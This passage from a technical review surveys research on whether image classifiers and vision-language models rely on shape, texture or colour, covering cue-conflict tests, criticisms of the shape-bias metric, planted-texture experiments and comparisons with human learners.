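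Even here, string length alone didn't determine a cue's availability. Transformers coped better with unreliable cues but had trouble learning long ones, while fully connected networks did the reverse and improved steadily on long strings as the training set grew. The comparison isn't exact, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Paren also found that, with a fixed number of training steps, a larger training set could slow a transformer's learning and lower its accuracy, so whether the same architecture learned a cue of a given length could depend on how many different examples it was trained on.

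## 2019–2026: From toy images to photographs and pretrained models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the cues into the training data. A network trained on ordinary photographs learns from correlations that nobody chose, but researchers can still control the test images. They can make images in which two cues indicate different classes, or remove one cue and measure how far accuracy falls.

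### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known test of this kind comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to repaint 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds with the surface patterns of 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or many bottles side by side. Both sets covered the same 16 classes. The 1,280 resulting cue-conflict images include one with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

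They had also tried silhouettes and outline drawings, which contain little or no texture. Networks recognised these much less well than people did, but perhaps only because such images look so unlike photographs. The repainted pictures are statistically closer to photographs.

The usual score for these images is the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

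where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the class of the shape, and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the class of the texture. Answers that match neither don't count. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored far lower, from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

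Much of this preference came from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this version had a shape bias of 81%. They also trained networks restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. These networks' top five guesses included the right class for 70% of images in ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% in the repainted version. Local patterns are therefore very predictive in ImageNet, and ERM does not discourage a network from using them.

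### How much of the picture each cue fills

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, while the object's shape takes up only part of it. The number of pixels a cue covers had a strong effect in the experiment with circles and squares, so it could matter here too.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this on toy images and the cue-conflict images. Each toy image combined two of ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. A ResNet-18 preferred the features that covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed, and none of colour, shape or texture had an advantage of its own. A colour also lost influence if its hue varied more, came closer to another class's colour, or was missing from some training images. However, the two features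 in each toy image were separate objects, while a single object carries all the cues in dSprites, so this result doesn't contradict colour's lead there.

They then tested an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, changing only the cue-conflict images. The table gives its shape bias and the share of all images on which its answer matched each cue, calculated from the published scores.

| Test images | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
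|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Background removed | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| Background removed, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| Background removed, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

The same network thus appears to rely more on texture or more on shape depending on the test images. The 66.3% doesn't measure its true bias either, because a blank background also makes the outline easier to see. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* had attributed the difference between 22% and 81% to a change in what the network had learned. But *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture from the test images raises ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted images does.

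### Weak cues and a misleading ratio

The last row of the table has the highest shape bias, although the network recognised fewer shapes than in the row above. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the team that coloured the MNIST digits) make this one of their objections in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

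They also object to the images themselves. Style transfer uses a network's internal features to separate "content" from "style", and the two needn't match what people mean by shape and texture. Across many models, accuracy on the supposed shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Accuracy on the supposed texture cue was partly related to accuracy on shapes, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information.

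Style transfer also doesn't control how strong each cue is. For example, a keyboard repainted with elephant skin is no longer recognisable as a keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People can hardly choose a texture they don't recognise, so part of the human shape bias of 95.9% may come from unclear textures.

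The scoring also distorts the results, because it considers only the preselected classes. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't a permitted class, the network gets credit for recognising a cat. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%.

### Testing each cue in its pure form

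Kim and colleagues replaced the images with a set called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, half of them recognisable mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and half by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement between people was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. For each cue, the score depends on the rank $r_i$ of the correct class among all the network's guesses for image $i$:

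$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct class ranked first scores 1, one ranked second scores 1/2, and one ranked hundredth scores 0.01. The texture preference is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of both sensitivities. For an ordinary ResNet-50, this preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The tests also give different results for the effects of training. Adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny disturbances, raised shape preference on the cue-conflict images more than methods designed to promote shape, but it had no significant effect on the new images. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' weights with less and less precision, the old test showed a growing preference for shape, while the new one showed declining sensitivity to both cues. The new test's result is easier to believe because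 the networks' ordinary accuracy was also falling.

But a network can recognise a cue on its own and still follow a different one when the two conflict. Ramé and colleagues' ERM network recognised grey digits well but followed colour when it conflicted with shape. The new test would show that such a network can recognise shapes, but not which cue controls its answers. The figure of 0.49 also depends on which classes represent each cue, since a different set of textures might be easier or harder to name.

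### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 classes, instead of putting cues in conflict. To disrupt shape, it cut each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. It reduced texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges, and removed colour by turning the picture grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names because the icons in the original experiment were silhouettes and may have nudged people towards shape.

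The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
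| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The study concludes that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. This contradicts Geirhos and colleagues less than the two titles suggest, because they measured which cue networks follow when shape and texture conflict, while this study measured which cue networks need to recognise objects. A network could follow texture in every conflict and still recognise most objects in images with the texture smoothed away.

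The study also removed more of the shape than of the texture. By its own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. The difference between 79.5% and 27.6% partly reflects this imbalance. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, which may confuse a network. Still, each tile was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture, so a network that needed only fine texture should have performed much better than this one did.

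ResNet-50s relied on different cues when trained on different kinds of images. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas, for example, have distinctive patterns but no fixed outline.

### Texture planted on photographs

None of these tests controls how well a cue predicted the label during training. Park and colleagues did so by blending an artificial texture into CIFAR-10 photographs, with one texture for each of the ten object classes. The object always determined the label, and the texture matched it at a rate $p$, which they call cue precision. The information that the texture gives about the label, in bits, is

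$$I = p\,\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, this is 0 at $p = 0.10$, about 1.7 at 0.75 and 3.3 at 1.

As with their textured digits, they trained linear classifiers on fixed representations, this time seven representations of the photographs.

| Texture matches object in training | Conflicting images: answer follows object | Conflicting images: answer follows texture | Accuracy with texture removed |
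|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |

The first 1.7 bits lowered accuracy on conflicting images by 12 points, and the remaining 1.6 bits lowered it by another 33.5. As with coloured digits, removing the last few exceptions had the largest effect. The final column helps to explain why. At a match rate of 75%, the classifiers still recognised objects almost as well as before when the texture was removed, so texture had only outweighed what they had learned about the objects. With no exceptions, they seem to have learned much less about the objects.

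When the texture always matched, making it more visible also increased how often classifiers followed it on conflicting images, from 60.3% at the faintest blend to 90.3% at the strongest. But a stronger blend hides more of the object, and accuracy on conflicting images fell from 70.4% to 52.0% even when the texture was uninformative. Lowering the quality of the training pictures didn't prevent the shortcut, because the texture remained perfectly predictive.

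Park and colleagues describe their hypothesis as being about early learning, but they trained these classifiers in only one phase, so the results can't show whether timing matters. Their evidence on timing comes from the networks they trained from scratch. Training first on uninformative textures helped those networks, but most of the benefit disappeared after one pass through data with a strong texture shortcut.

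Networks trained on photographs can also come to rely mainly on colour. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave each CIFAR-10 class its own tint. An ordinarily trained network scored 16.5% on this benchmark and 94.8% on plain CIFAR-10. Two methods that use a language model to guide training reached only 18.2% and 18.5% on the tinted benchmark.

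### People learning planted cues

People and ImageNet-trained networks have seen very different things before they face a cue-conflict image. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, made the comparison fairer by teaching both the same five new categories. Each picture showed a figure built from coloured patches, and both the figure's shape and a second cue indicated its category. The second cue was the location and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. The test included pictures with both cues, with conflicting cues, and with only one cue.

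People used shape when the second cue was patch location, segment colour or patch size. They scored 20–24% on pictures that contained only the second cue, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from a fifth of the training pictures, which made the second cue more predictive than shape. People still used shape, while a ResNet-50 now relied almost entirely on the second cue.

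The colour of the whole figure was an exception. When it was as predictive as shape, 12 of 25 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more predictive, only 7 relied on shape. So people do respond to how predictive a cue is, at least when the other cue is as easy to see as overall colour. This comparison is also the closest to the colour and shape cues of dSprites, and it shows no general human preference for shape.

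A further experiment removed shape and left one other cue to learn at a time. People scored 98.7% with overall colour and 52.4% with patch size, but only 21.5% with segment colour and 17.5% with patch location. Telling people which cue to look for, and showing each picture for three seconds instead of one, didn't noticeably help. The network learned all four cues. So some of what looks like a human preference for shape is an inability to learn some other cues, perhaps because keeping track of many patches overloads memory. In the terms used for networks, these cues have low availability to people.

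Malhotra and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that had been trained on the repainted ImageNet and had a strong shape bias on cue-conflict images. It still relied on the second cue once that cue was more predictive, even when they froze 49 of its 50 layers. Park and colleagues' photograph classifiers also adopted a shortcut, although their underlying representation never changed.

### Vision-language models and their prompts

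A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so a user can ask it to attend to one cue. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested many such models on the cue-conflict images. When asked to choose a class, the models had shape biases from 53% to 74%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but below the human score.

Prompts had a limited effect on the models' shape bias. InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. Prompts generally pushed models towards texture more easily than towards shape. An automated search on the test images found some of the most effective prompts, so an ordinary user might achieve less. Instructions also had a limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell only to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape. Unclear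 textures may partly explain this, and they affect the models' scores too.

Tests with simpler objects avoid this problem. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, photographed toy blocks and gave them invented names. A model might be told that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", then have to name a yellow cube. Versions of Gemini, GPT and Claude showed a moderate preference for shape over colour on average. The preference was usually stronger with photographs than with written descriptions, though the reverse was true when Claude had to pick the odd one out. In descriptions, the models gave more weight to whichever property came first, so "color red and shape cube" led to more choices by colour than the reverse order.

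In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) altered 90 named objects step by step and compared five models' judgments with 2,400 human judgments. Both people and models were less willing to keep an object's name when its shape changed than when its texture changed. The models were more lenient, often accepting altered objects that people rejected. One step of deformation and one step of new texture aren't equally large changes, so the agreement between people and models is better supported than the ranking of shape above texture.

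A preference for shape also doesn't mean that a model recognises shapes well. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) reports that leading models of the time were well below human level at matching identical shapes that differed in orientation, texture or colour.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Stroop test from psychology, in which the word "red" might appear in blue ink. CLIP identified the word in 97.8% of conflicting images but the ink colour in only about 20%. With the letters scrambled into a meaningless string, CLIP's answers matched the ink about 78% of the time. So CLIP could detect the colour, and the interference came mainly from the word's meaning rather than the presence of letters.

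Prompt wording affected accuracy much more in this test, and sometimes had the opposite of its intended effect. Qwen2-VL named the ink color correctly in 60.0% of conflicting images when asked for it directly, but in 31.1% with a longer prompt that also included an instruction to ignore the word. With other wordings, its accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word draws attention to it, but this remains a guess because the two prompts also differed in other ways. All six of their text-generating models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

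### What recurs on photographs

The effect of a cue's predictivity has the broadest support outside toy images. It appears in CIFAR-10 photographs with planted textures, in the repainted ImageNet, and in the backgrounds of Waterbirds. The effect of a cue's size also appears in Waterbirds and in the cue-conflict images with their backgrounds removed. However, most of this evidence comes from photographs that researchers altered.

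Colour's advantage over shape in toy images only partly carries over to photographs. A network trained on photographs can rely mainly on a tint that identifies the class, but the basic ResNet-50 kept 92.4% of its accuracy when ImageNet photographs were converted to greyscale. Networks seem to favour colour when it is a reliable cue, and in ImageNet it usually isn't reliable enough.

Other results still come only from artificial images. None of these studies has tested whether the order of scale, shape and orientation from dSprites holds for photographs, where all three change together as an object turns or moves away. The maze agents whose apparent choice between colour and shape depended on a single colour channel have not been tested on photographs in these studies either.
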